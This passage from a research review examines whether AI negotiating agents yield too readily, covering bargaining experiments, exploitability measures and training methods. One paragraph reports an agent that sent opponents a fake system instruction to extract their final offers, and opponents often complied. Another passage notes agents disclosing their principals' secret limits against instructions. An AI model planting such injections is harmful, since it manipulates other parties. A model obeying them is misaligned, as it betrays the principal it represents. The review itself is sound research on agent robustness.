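Language models do concede in some settings. Some models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested gave in even to pointless threats, agents in Anthropic's conflicting-tasks experiment gave up their users' goals to end a dispute, and agents that haggle over prices regularly concede. If the models in Payne's games had a trained aversion to conceding, it probably applied only to certain kinds of conflict.

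Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such an aversion could come from training data. Models learn about nuclear crises from writers such as Schelling and Kahn, who dwell on threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate states' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely appear in the data. There is comparatively little writing on how to end a war or accept defeat.

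Another possible source is the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Payne thinks this stage may have given GPT-5.2 a restraint that a deadline later overcame. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the study by Rivera and colleagues reports that the most escalatory of the five models was the only one without this training, which gives some support to the idea that the training reduces aggression. The evidence is weak because it rests on one model, which will have differed from the others in other ways too. A developer could test the idea properly by having the same model play before and after this stage.

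League and Dawson propose an experiment to find out whether escalation comes from the game or the model. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary whether players choose from a list or write their own moves, and whether they receive an objective or set their own. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. A few further changes would test the reluctance to concede directly:

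| Change to Payne's game | If the game's incentives explain the missing concessions | If a trained aversion explains them |
|---|---|---|
| Let the sides agree on a division of territory and stop | Models concede when a deal is better than fighting | Models still refuse |
| Remove the warnings about backing down | Models concede more often | Little changes |
| Keep the rules and payoffs, but describe a dispute between two companies | Little changes | Models concede more often, if the aversion comes from writing on nuclear strategy |

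None of these changes would show whether firmness makes an opponent yield. In Payne's games, a model chose how firm to be in response to its opponent's actions, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The accidents in his games could help, because the program imposed them at random. A researcher could compare how opponents responded to actions that an accident had made more aggressive with how they responded when the same choices were carried out unchanged. Payne has published his data, but there are at most 46 accidents to study, so only a large effect could be detected.

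It would be better to replace one player with a simple program that yields a set percentage of the time, and to tell the model the percentage. In the chicken game described earlier, standing firm is the better choice only if the opponent yields more than 80 per cent of the time. A model that responds to incentives should therefore stand firm against a program that yields 95 per cent of the time and concede to one that yields 50 per cent. A model with a trained aversion to conceding would stand firm against both.

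## Whether AI agents that yield are exploited

In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost to opponents that had worked out that it would hold back. A company whose agent gives way on price could lose money in a similar way. Researchers have shown that some AI agents get consistently worse terms than others, but it is harder to tell why, because an agent can get poor terms by conceding too readily or by bargaining badly in other ways.

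### How to measure exploitability

A researcher could measure a policy's exploitability by running it against two opponents, one that doesn't know the policy and one that knows it and plays the best reply. The exploitability is the principal's average payoff against the first opponent minus its average payoff against the second, with failed negotiations scored at the disagreement outcome. An agent that always yields in the chicken game has an exploitability of 3 points, the loss calculated earlier.

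An agent doesn't become steadily more exploitable as it yields more often. If it yields 79 per cent of the time, an opponent who knows this still does best by yielding, and the agent averages 5.6. If it yields 81 per cent of the time, the informed opponent stands firm and the agent averages −0.3, less than the 2 it would get by always yielding. An agent that never yields cannot be exploited by this measure, but it crashes into any opponent that has already committed to standing firm.

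The hard part is finding the best reply to a language model. One method is to freeze a copy of the model and train an opponent against it. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained small models against a fixed GPT-4.1, though their aim was to improve the small models. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, treated each prompted agent as a strategy, estimated the payoffs when these strategies played each other, and looked for equilibria. Such estimates can also show which opponent in the set does the most damage to each agent. An opponent outside the set might do more, so the result would be a minimum estimate of how much the agent can be exploited.

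Most other researchers have tested agents against opponents that had no information about the agents' policies. Two measures help distinguish yielding from weak bargaining skill in these tests: how often an agent reaches a deal, and how good its terms are when it does.

| Compared with other agents | Better terms per deal | Worse terms per deal |
|---|---|---|
| **More deals** | More skilled | More willing to yield |
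| **Fewer deals** | Firmer | Less skilled |

An agent that differs from others only in conceding more readily should close more deals, but on worse terms. If it closes fewer deals and still gets worse terms, its bargaining has some other problem. The table is a rough guide, because an agent can both concede readily and be unskilled.

### What a weaker agent cost its principal

Anthropic ran *Project Deal* as four parallel markets with the same 69 employees. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The employees did not know that the models differed.

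Many belongings sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of a typical sale. However, agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

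Haiku also completed about two fewer deals per person. If it had merely been more willing to concede, it should have completed more. The sale of a lab-grown ruby suggests that its bigger mistakes were asking for too little and not getting buyers to compete. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked for $60, attracted several interested buyers, and sold the ruby for $65. If Haiku had refused to concede and still found a buyer, it would have got $40, so its concession explains only $5 of the $30 difference.

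The employees had little idea that they had lost anything. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People rarely see what another agent would have got for the same item, so a principal may keep using an exploitable agent for a long time.

As noted earlier, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, and buyers who gave them paid, if anything, 56 cents more. A sample of 69 people could have missed a moderate effect, but Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had a similar result. Agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and the researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

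### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Instructions mattered more in a competition run from MIT, where people from over 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In one task, they negotiated the price of a chair. The others, a rental contract and a job offer, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions across issues.

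*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) is an early report on about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers used a language model to score each prompt for warmth and for dominance. Agents with warm prompts were instructed to be friendly and sympathetic, and those with dominant prompts to be assertive and pursue their own interests. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the prompts.

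- **Deals reached:** Warm agents reached more deals. Dominance had no significant effect.
- **Value claimed:** When they did reach a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more.
- **Value created:** Over all the negotiations with several issues, warm agents created more joint value, but only because fewer of their talks collapsed. Dominant agents created less joint value in the deals they made.

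Warm agents made more deals but on worse terms, so some of them were probably yielding. In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents still earned more points overall, because they gained more from the extra deals than they lost from the weaker terms.

One contestant's agent, called "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. The organisers had told every agent that it could leave, which made walking away easier than it might be for an agent ordered to close a deal. Dominance alone did not reduce the number of deals, so the agent's coldness was probably the problem. "Therapist 2.0" was equally determined to claim as much value as possible, but it was prompted to build rapport first, and it did well on both the number of deals and their terms.

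An agent's politeness therefore doesn't determine whether it concedes on price. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

### When a refusal costs little

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), by Qian, Zhu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, found that the most aggressive agents did best in a trading game. First, 216 people played in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing trades, three times each. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions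 with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents, which are ordinary programs written for this game.

A Bayesian agent begins with every possible combination of values for the other players. When a player accepts or refuses a trade, the agent rules out the values that do not fit that choice. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepts any offer that leaves it better off.

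The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. The agents still captured 74 to 80 per cent of the available gains. In the three-colour version, people captured 59 per cent and GPT-4o 62 per cent. The language models made generous offers, sometimes offering five chips for one or proposing trades that would have lost them money. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for.

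The chip game and the MIT competition gave different results partly because a refusal had different consequences. A refused offer in the chip game used up one of nine turns and gave the Bayesian agents information about the other players. In the MIT competition, an opponent that walked away left the ruthless agent with nothing. Suppose an agent can ask for 50 per cent of the gains, with a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, or for 70 per cent, with a 50 per cent chance. If a refusal ends the talks, the smaller demand yields an average of 45 per cent of the gains and the larger one 35 per cent. If the agent can try up to three times with the same odds, the smaller demand averages 50 per cent and the larger one 61 per cent.

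The studies also measured different things. Qian and colleagues reported each group's total gains, and every group contained only one type of player. If one Bayesian agent takes an extra dollar from another, the total stays the same. The Bayesian agents' high totals therefore show that they were better at finding worthwhile trades. The MIT figures for value claimed show what one agent got at another's expense.

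The chip game cannot show whether a Bayesian agent would exploit GPT-4o, because the language models never played against Bayesian agents. Qian and colleagues think more extractive opponents could probably take advantage of the language models' generosity. GPT-4o's generosity did little harm in its own group, where the other players were just as generous.

### Agents that give in too soon

Bergemann and colleagues had five models, all from 2025 or earlier, bargain with each other over 600 products. Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Each side had a private limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept. These limits left room for a deal on 400 of the products but not on the other 200.

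As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most of any model. In each round, it raised its bid by an average of 67 per cent of the gap between its last bid and the most it could pay. OpenAI's o3 conceded the least, at 47 per cent. If each had bid $50 and could pay up to $100, Gemini's next bid would be $83.50 and o3's $73.50. Gemini ended up with 24 per cent of the gains in the deals it made, and o3 with 47 per cent.

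Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals how much it is willing to pay. That can explain Gemini's poor terms, but not why it reached the fewest deals of any buyer (86 per cent, against 98 per cent for o3), since quick concessions should have helped it to close. The concession figures come only from completed deals, so they do not cover the talks that failed. Gemini spent the fewest rounds bargaining, and it may have accepted too early in some negotiations and quit too early in others.

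As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model and still took 77 per cent of the gains, because it opened at about three times its minimum price while the others opened at about twice theirs. An agent's concession speed is therefore of little use without its opening price. For example, a seller with a minimum of $100 that opens at $304 and gives up 55 per cent of the gap between the two prices is still asking $192, while one with the same minimum that opens at $200 and gives up 43 per cent is asking $157.

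The best evidence of exploitation comes from the 200 products where no deal could suit both sides, so the seller should have refused every price the buyer could afford. Yet when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5 per cent of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. Averaged over all five buyers, their rates were only 2.3 and 1.9 per cent, so practically all of these losses came against o3. If the sellers had simply been making arithmetic mistakes, they would have sold at a loss to the other buyers too. A company that had tested GPT-4.1 against only the other four buyers would have concluded that it never sold at a loss.

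In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the weakest models agreed to some loss-making contracts. This is the same kind of error, since the party that lost money would have done better with no deal. The strongest models avoided such contracts and negotiated for longer, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest. Before the cost of delay, they captured 98.9 per cent of the available value, compared with 91 per cent for the weakest. Some of the early agreements were therefore premature, although a model that cannot work out its own profit will also accept bad contracts even if it has no tendency to please the other side.

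Conversation may add to the pressure. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5 mini rose from 42 to 51 per cent. With other models, outcomes shifted towards the seller, so banning conversation would not protect every principal.

### Why a concession curve can mislead

Researchers have tried to detect premature yielding from the pattern of offers alone. In Shah, Agarwal and colleagues' *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a buyer who could pay up to $235,000 for a house bargained with a seller who would accept $225,000 or more. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared the results with earlier data from people.

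For each side, they fitted this curve to the offers:

offer in turn *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The curve is S-shaped, so offers can change slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. The number *a* sets how sudden the change is, *b* how far the offers move, *c* when the fastest change comes, and *d* the level around which they move. From these, the researchers calculated two measures:

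- **Burstiness** is the pace multiplied by the distance, after both have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is high when an agent makes a large concession suddenly.
- **The Concession-Rigidity Index** is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. It estimates the share of the negotiation in which the agent was not conceding quickly.

Human sellers had an index of 0.72 over 5.6 turns, so their rapid concessions lasted only about a turn and a half. The GPT-4.1 mini buyer had an index of almost zero, meaning its offers moved at a fairly even pace. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that it gave in too early.

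The GPT-4.1 mini buyer typically paid $225,000, which was the seller's minimum and the best price the buyer could get, so the seller gave up the entire $10,000 that the two could have divided. GPT-4o mini sellers also typically sold for $225,000, although their index of 0.74 made them look more rigid than people. The index measures when offers change but not by how much, and an agent can make very small concessions at an even pace or one ruinous concession all at once.

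Some sellers disobeyed their instructions and told the buyer their minimum price. In the later part of the study, which varied each side's bargaining power, the printed instructions gave both strong and weak buyers a target of $225,000, which was also the seller's minimum. A buyer that bid $225,000 and stayed there may just have been following its prompt.

In that part of the study, the models also lost an advantage easily. With a strong position and no pressure to buy, o4-mini typically paid $225,000 when the prompt left out the house description and nearby home prices, but $235,000, the most it could, when the prompt included them. People in the original negotiations usually settled at $230,000. However, every model played only against itself, so the prices show which role a model favoured but don't measure how well it would defend a principal against an unfamiliar opponent.

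### Opponents that know an agent's limits

A seller that reveals its minimum price tells the opponent how far it can be pushed. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied what happens when both sides know this from the start. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in negotiations over a single item. In one condition, the agents knew only whether a profitable deal was possible. In another, they knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value.

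The effect was greatest when one side could make a single offer and the other could only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer took 69 per cent of the gains when they knew only that a deal was possible, and 97 per cent when they knew the buyer's exact value. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27 per cent to 0.4 per cent. This setup is the ultimatum game, and the results show the problem that Yudkowsky's random refusals are meant to solve.

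With four messages instead of two, exact information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 per cent. But the deals became much more lopsided, with the average score falling from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where an even split scores 1. If all the deals had been alike, that would be a change from a 70–30 split to about 94–6. More deals on worse terms is what we would expect if one side were yielding, and the side that had to respond usually got the worse terms.

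Longer negotiations protected most models. When the limit rose from two messages to six, the score under full information rose from 0.24 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. Grok 4.7's results remained lopsided, with sellers getting 99 per cent when they started and 17 per cent when the buyer did. In 57 per cent of its six-message negotiations with full information, GPT-5.1 made an offer in the fifth message, when the other side could no longer make a counteroffer. Three-quarters of those offers demanded more than its previous one.

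Objecting sometimes worked. In a trade involving several goods, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised its own share from 27 to 93 per cent. The other agent pointed this out and got a fairer deal.

The victim of exploitation can also lose more than the exploiter gains. In trades between two GPT-6 Sol agents where one had more opportunity to profit at the other's expense, exact information increased that agent's gains by 11 per cent of the total available, while the other agent lost 22.5 per cent. This is a reason to define exploitability by the principal's loss, since the opponent's profit can understate the harm.

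An agent that knows its opponent's limit may still not know how that opponent will bargain. Two sellers may both be able to accept $225,000, but one may accept it at the first request while the other holds out for $230,000. Erdogan and colleagues also gave the information to both sides in most of their tests. When only one side had it and the other made the first offer, the informed side sometimes still got less.

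Some agents can get their opponents to reveal how far they will concede. In the MIT competition, an agent called "Inject+Voss" sent opponents a message that looked like a system instruction and asked them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one. The message promised that the answers would stay hidden. Opponents often complied, and the agent then pressed for terms close to their final offers. It claimed more value than any other agent in the early data, but its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with. A firmer concession rule would not have helped an opponent that had already disclosed its final offer. The competition's overall winner had instructions to withhold such information.

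### Repeated play among hostile opponents

Most of these agents had no earlier dealings with each other and kept no memory of them afterwards. Kenneth Payne, who later designed the nuclear crisis games, and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied repeated meetings in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but either can gain by defecting. Strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase, while low scorers died out. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

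OpenAI's models cooperated heavily, which was disastrous for them in hostile conditions. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. Claude was the most forgiving and was often willing to cooperate again after an opponent had exploited it.

To see why the length of a match matters so much, suppose each player gets 3 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

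| Agent's policy | Loss to an informed opponent, 90% chance of another round | Loss to an informed opponent, 25% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 4 |
| Tit for tat | 0 | 3.7 |

Losses are per match, compared with cooperation throughout. In the long match, an opponent that knows an agent always cooperates will defect every time. The same opponent does best to cooperate with tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In the short match, there is rarely a later round to retaliate in, so tit for tat is almost as exploitable as an agent that never retaliates. Only an agent that defects from the beginning is safe there, but it gives up any chance of cooperation.

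In the tournaments, as in Chupilkin's games of attack or wait but unlike in chicken, the best reply to a hostile move is another hostile move. The tournaments are therefore better evidence about trusting hostile opponents than about avoiding destructive conflicts. But they show that an agent's generosity can be harmless or ruinous depending on who else is playing. Opponents may also change over time. Qian and colleagues suggest that people may make more aggressive demands once they realise they are bargaining with generous language models.

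### Separating yielding from weak bargaining skill

In Project Deal, the Yale tournament and the MIT competition, the agents differed in more than how readily they conceded. The first two compared different models, which also vary in their opening offers, patience and arithmetic. The MIT competition used a single model, but a contestant who wrote good instructions about warmth may also have written good instructions about preparation.

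Liang and Xu's results come closer to showing exploitation, because one very capable model did badly only on the terms it agreed to. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model avoided loss-making contracts, so it could evidently tell a profit from a loss. Yet it kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other companies' leading models, the lowest share of any seller in those pairings. It may have yielded only as a seller, though, since buyers did very well when Qwen models bargained with each other.

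*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) examined the bargaining process. Its agents ran on a different Qwen model and negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, delivery time and warranty. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. A skilled seller could use the list to concede on terms that mattered little to it and ask for a better price in return.

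Sellers that had the list did worse than sellers without it, and their buyers did better. In their written reasoning, the agents usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly and early. They then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without consistently getting something for themselves. For each new offer, the researchers compared how far it moved towards the other side's wishes with how much it gained on the agent's own main priorities. The informed side often made the concessions that brought it the least in return.

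That looks like an agent yielding even though it understood its opponent. But the agents may also have lacked the skill to get something in return for a concession. Cosentino and colleagues tested a remedy by requiring each agent to write down what it would give and what it would ask for before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

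*PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on business-school cases, finds that leading AI agents perform at the level of MBA students. If models stop making elementary mistakes as they improve, more of the remaining difference in the terms they get will come from how willing they are to concede.

An experiment could separate the causes by having one model write all the messages while a formula like that of Faratin and colleagues sets each offer. The opening price and private limit would stay the same, and the researchers would vary only how quickly the formula conceded. They would then train a separate opponent against each version and record both prices and failed deals. If the opponents gained much more from the quick version than from the slow one, the difference would be the loss caused by yielding. If they did equally well against both, for example by getting the model to reveal its limit,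 the principal would need an agent that keeps secrets better, and conceding more slowly would not help.

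## Whether agents can be trained to back down at the right time

Developers can change how readily a model concedes. Fine-tuning for surrogate goals, for example, controlled how often a model gave in to one kind of threat. Teaching an agent when to concede is harder. Training that only penalises conflict makes the agent easier to exploit, while training that only rewards firmness leads it into conflicts it should have avoided. The principal needs an agent whose willingness to concede is calibrated to the cost of conflict, the stake, the chance that the opponent will yield, and the chance that the opponent will learn from a concession to make further demands.

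### A test with four disputes

Suppose a supplier's agent threatens to stop deliveries unless a factory's agent makes an extra payment. If the factory pays, it loses that money and may face more demands because the first one worked. Refusing costs nothing if the supplier backs down, but otherwise deliveries stop.

1. The supplier demands 10. A stoppage would cost the factory 50, and the supplier is as likely to yield as not.
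2. The supplier also has a warehouse full of unsold parts, so the chance that it yields is 90 per cent.
3. The factory cannot run without this part, so a stoppage would cost 500. The chance that the supplier yields is still 90 per cent.
4. The supplier demands 20 instead of 10, and if the factory pays, it will demand 20 again on each of the next two orders.

The table shows the average loss of three agents, assuming that a refusal ends the demands.

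| Dispute | Always yields | Never yields | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Even chance of a stoppage | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 2. Supplier will probably yield | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Stoppage would be ruinous | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 4. Larger demand, then repeated | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 90 | 130 | 75 |

In the fourth dispute, neither change alone would justify refusing, because one payment of 20 or three payments of 10 would still cost less than the average loss of 50 from refusing. Together they would, because three payments of 20 cost 60.

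The first three disputes alone would be a poor test. The agent that always yields loses 30 in them, close to the calibrated agent's 25, and its weakness appears only against an opponent that learns from the first payment. Training can also miss this weakness if the reward covers one negotiation at a time. Paying in the fourth dispute then seems to cost 20 instead of 60, and training will reinforce the mistake.

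### Training on one negotiation at a time

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Bergemann and colleagues used it to teach two small Qwen models to haggle. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led them to close fewer deals. After reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, they closed more deals but gave up some of the improvement in terms. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

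Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built that distinction into the reward for a buyer with 30 billion parameters. A completed deal scored:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

A buyer with a budget of $50 who pays $35 for something that cost the seller $30 scores 15/20, or 0.75. If the seller's cost is $60, any purchase gives a negative score, and walking away gives 0.

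Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, and then so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock and scored 0. It then learned to combine low openings with concessions and persuasion, and its scores rose again. The trained buyer got better terms than models more than ten times its size. It also stayed effective against hostile sellers and against stronger ones it had not faced in training.

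Reinforcement learning can therefore teach an agent to concede when stubbornness loses it deals. But a breakdown in these negotiations never scored below 0, so the buyer could not learn that some conflicts are worse than a bad deal. The seller also kept the same policy throughout, while real opponents may change theirs.

### How two learning agents drift into greed

Standard reinforcement learning treats the opponent as part of a fixed environment, even when the opponent is learning too. In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each agent therefore learns to defect without accounting for the other learning the same thing, and both end up with 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

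Language models might escape this trap, because they start with cooperative habits learned from people. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in three games of ten rounds each:

- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example, but the researchers called the moves A and B to make the game harder to recognise.
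- **Split No-Comm:** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know the values. If they claim more of an item than there is, the game divides it in proportion to their claims.
- **Trust-and-Split:** Two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message, which may be a lie, and then both claim coins at the same time. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round.

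In Trust-and-Split, the agents earn the most points together if they tell the truth and give every coin to whichever has the winning hand. Each then gets 100 points in the rounds it wins and 0 in the others, an average of 50. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points.

The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model playing against itself. All of them ended up near the greedy payoffs in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out more cooperative and became less so with training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The reward depended only on each agent's own payoff and had no explicit term for greed.

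### How Advantage Alignment changes the learning signal

An agent's advantage in a round measures how much better it did after its move than it does on average in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces moves with a positive advantage. Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which three of them had earlier helped to design for small neural networks. For agent 1's move in round *t*, the new signal is:

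*A*₁(*t*) + *βγA*₂(*t*) × [*γA*₁(*t* − 1) + *γ*²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …]

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two agents' advantages, *β* sets the strength of the added term, and *γ*, which is slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The part in square brackets measures how well agent 1 has been doing lately. The added term reinforces moves that help agent 2 if agent 1 has done well, and moves that hurt agent 2 if agent 1 has done badly.

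Suppose *β* is 1, *γ* is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. Agent 1 now gives up some coins, so it loses 1 and agent 2 gains 3. If agent 1 gained 2 in the earlier round, the signal is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.86, so training reinforces the gift. If it lost 2 in that round, the signal is −5.86, so training discourages the gift. Ordinary training corresponds to a *β* of 0, so the signal is −1 in both cases and training discourages generosity to everyone.

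The method needs both agents' payoffs during training, but the trained agent has only the information an ordinary player would have. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds one term for each of the other agents.

Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters this way in eight runs. For comparison, they trained unconditional cooperators by rewarding them for the two agents' combined payoff. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

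| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Greedy opponents cut the cooperators' payoff by almost two-thirds. When paired with each other, the Advantage Alignment agents got most of the benefit of cooperation. Against a greedy opponent, they scored only about a point less than a greedy agent did. They also took some advantage of the cooperators. The pattern was similar in Split No-Comm, where two Advantage Alignment agents scored 109.8 points each and two greedy agents scored 82.5 each.

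A harder test, close to the exploitability measure described earlier, is to freeze an agent and train an opponent against it. The researchers first did this to GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, with its reasoning set to low effort. After about 50 training steps, the opponent began to exploit it. Sometimes the opponent claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. When the researchers trained an opponent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, cooperating was the best strategy the opponent found.

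The method is not yet reliable. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs training another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Prompting an untrained model to play tit for tat worked only in the prisoner's dilemma.

Advantage Alignment also teaches only part of what a calibrated agent needs. It makes generosity safe by teaching retaliation, which sacrifices little in these games because claiming everything is already the best reply to a greedy opponent. In chicken, retaliation means a crash, which leaves the agent 12 points worse off than yielding under the payoffs used earlier (−10 instead of 2). If the opponent responds to the crash by yielding from then on, and the agent yields too, the agent gains 3 points a round (5 instead of 2). The crash is worthwhile only if more than four rounds remain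 after it, or more than nine if the payoff for a crash is −25. An agent would not learn to make that calculation from any of the three games.

### How an opponent can train an agent to yield

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained models on repeated chicken. If both drivers swerved, each got 2. If only one swerved, that driver got 1 and the other got 3. If neither swerved, they crashed and each lost 5. The players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and each game lasted 20 rounds.

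At first, both copies used ordinary reinforcement learning and updated after every game. In each training run, one copy settled into going straight and the other into swerving. The copy that scored higher varied from run to run, so both averaged 2.00.

The researchers then turned one copy into a "shaper", which kept a running count of the outcomes and updated only after every five games, while its opponent updated after each game. The shaper's reward therefore included the effect of its moves on what the opponent learned. Early in training, the shaper began to swerve much less often. Against a driver who goes straight, swerving gives 1 and going straight gives −5, so the opponent's training taught it to swerve. By the end, the shaper averaged 2.98 and the opponent 1.01. Even opponents that initially swerved only about a quarter of the time finished with 1.05.

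The extra information alone did not explain this. An ordinary learner that received a count of earlier outcomes usually came out ahead in one version of the game and always came out behind in another, depending on the two players' starting habits.

The opponent learned to yield without anyone deciding that it should. Each update improved its reply to the shaper, yet it finished with the worst payoff short of a crash. An agent that keeps learning from its own negotiations could learn a habit of conceding in the same way from an opponent with no access to its code.

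Freezing the agent's parameters would not fully protect it, because a model can still adapt during a long match by using the record of earlier moves. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks to adapt this way in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. When they froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one, pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. But when two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

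Shaping can help both sides when their interests are closer. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners in the study by Garcia Segura and colleagues mostly settled for hares and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

A developer can check for harmful shaping by running the agent through the same test disputes after every update. If the agent starts paying in the second dispute above, where the supplier is probably bluffing, its recent opponents may have taught it to.

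### Which opponents to train against

An agent that trains only against copies of itself may learn habits that work badly with other agents. In the ordinary chicken runs, each pair settled who would swerve, and the researchers kept the pairs together for testing. Two drivers from different runs might both have learned to go straight, and could crash repeatedly if paired. Stastny and colleagues found a similar problem when they paired agents that had learned different ideas of fairness.

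One partial remedy is to train the agent against earlier versions of itself. Piche and colleagues did this in half of their training games. Without it, the agents fell back to greedy payoffs in Split No-Comm, though they still did well in the other two games.

Weis and colleagues trained agents against a wider mixture of opponents. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies chosen at random, without being told which was which. They learned to cooperate, but agents that met only another learner, or knew from the start whom they were facing, ended up defecting. Having to work out what kind of opponent they faced made the agents adapt, which a calibrated agent also has to do.

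An agent training on the game of chicken would need opponents that yield at many different rates, including some that never yield. If every opponent eventually gives way, the agent will learn that it never has to. Some opponents should also remember a concession and return with another demand, as in the fourth dispute.

The pool should probably include mistakes as well. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that random errors in carrying out moves pushed agent populations towards aggression when the starting mix was biased. An agent that has never seen an accidental escalation may mistake one for an attack, as the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises did.

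### What current benchmarks measure

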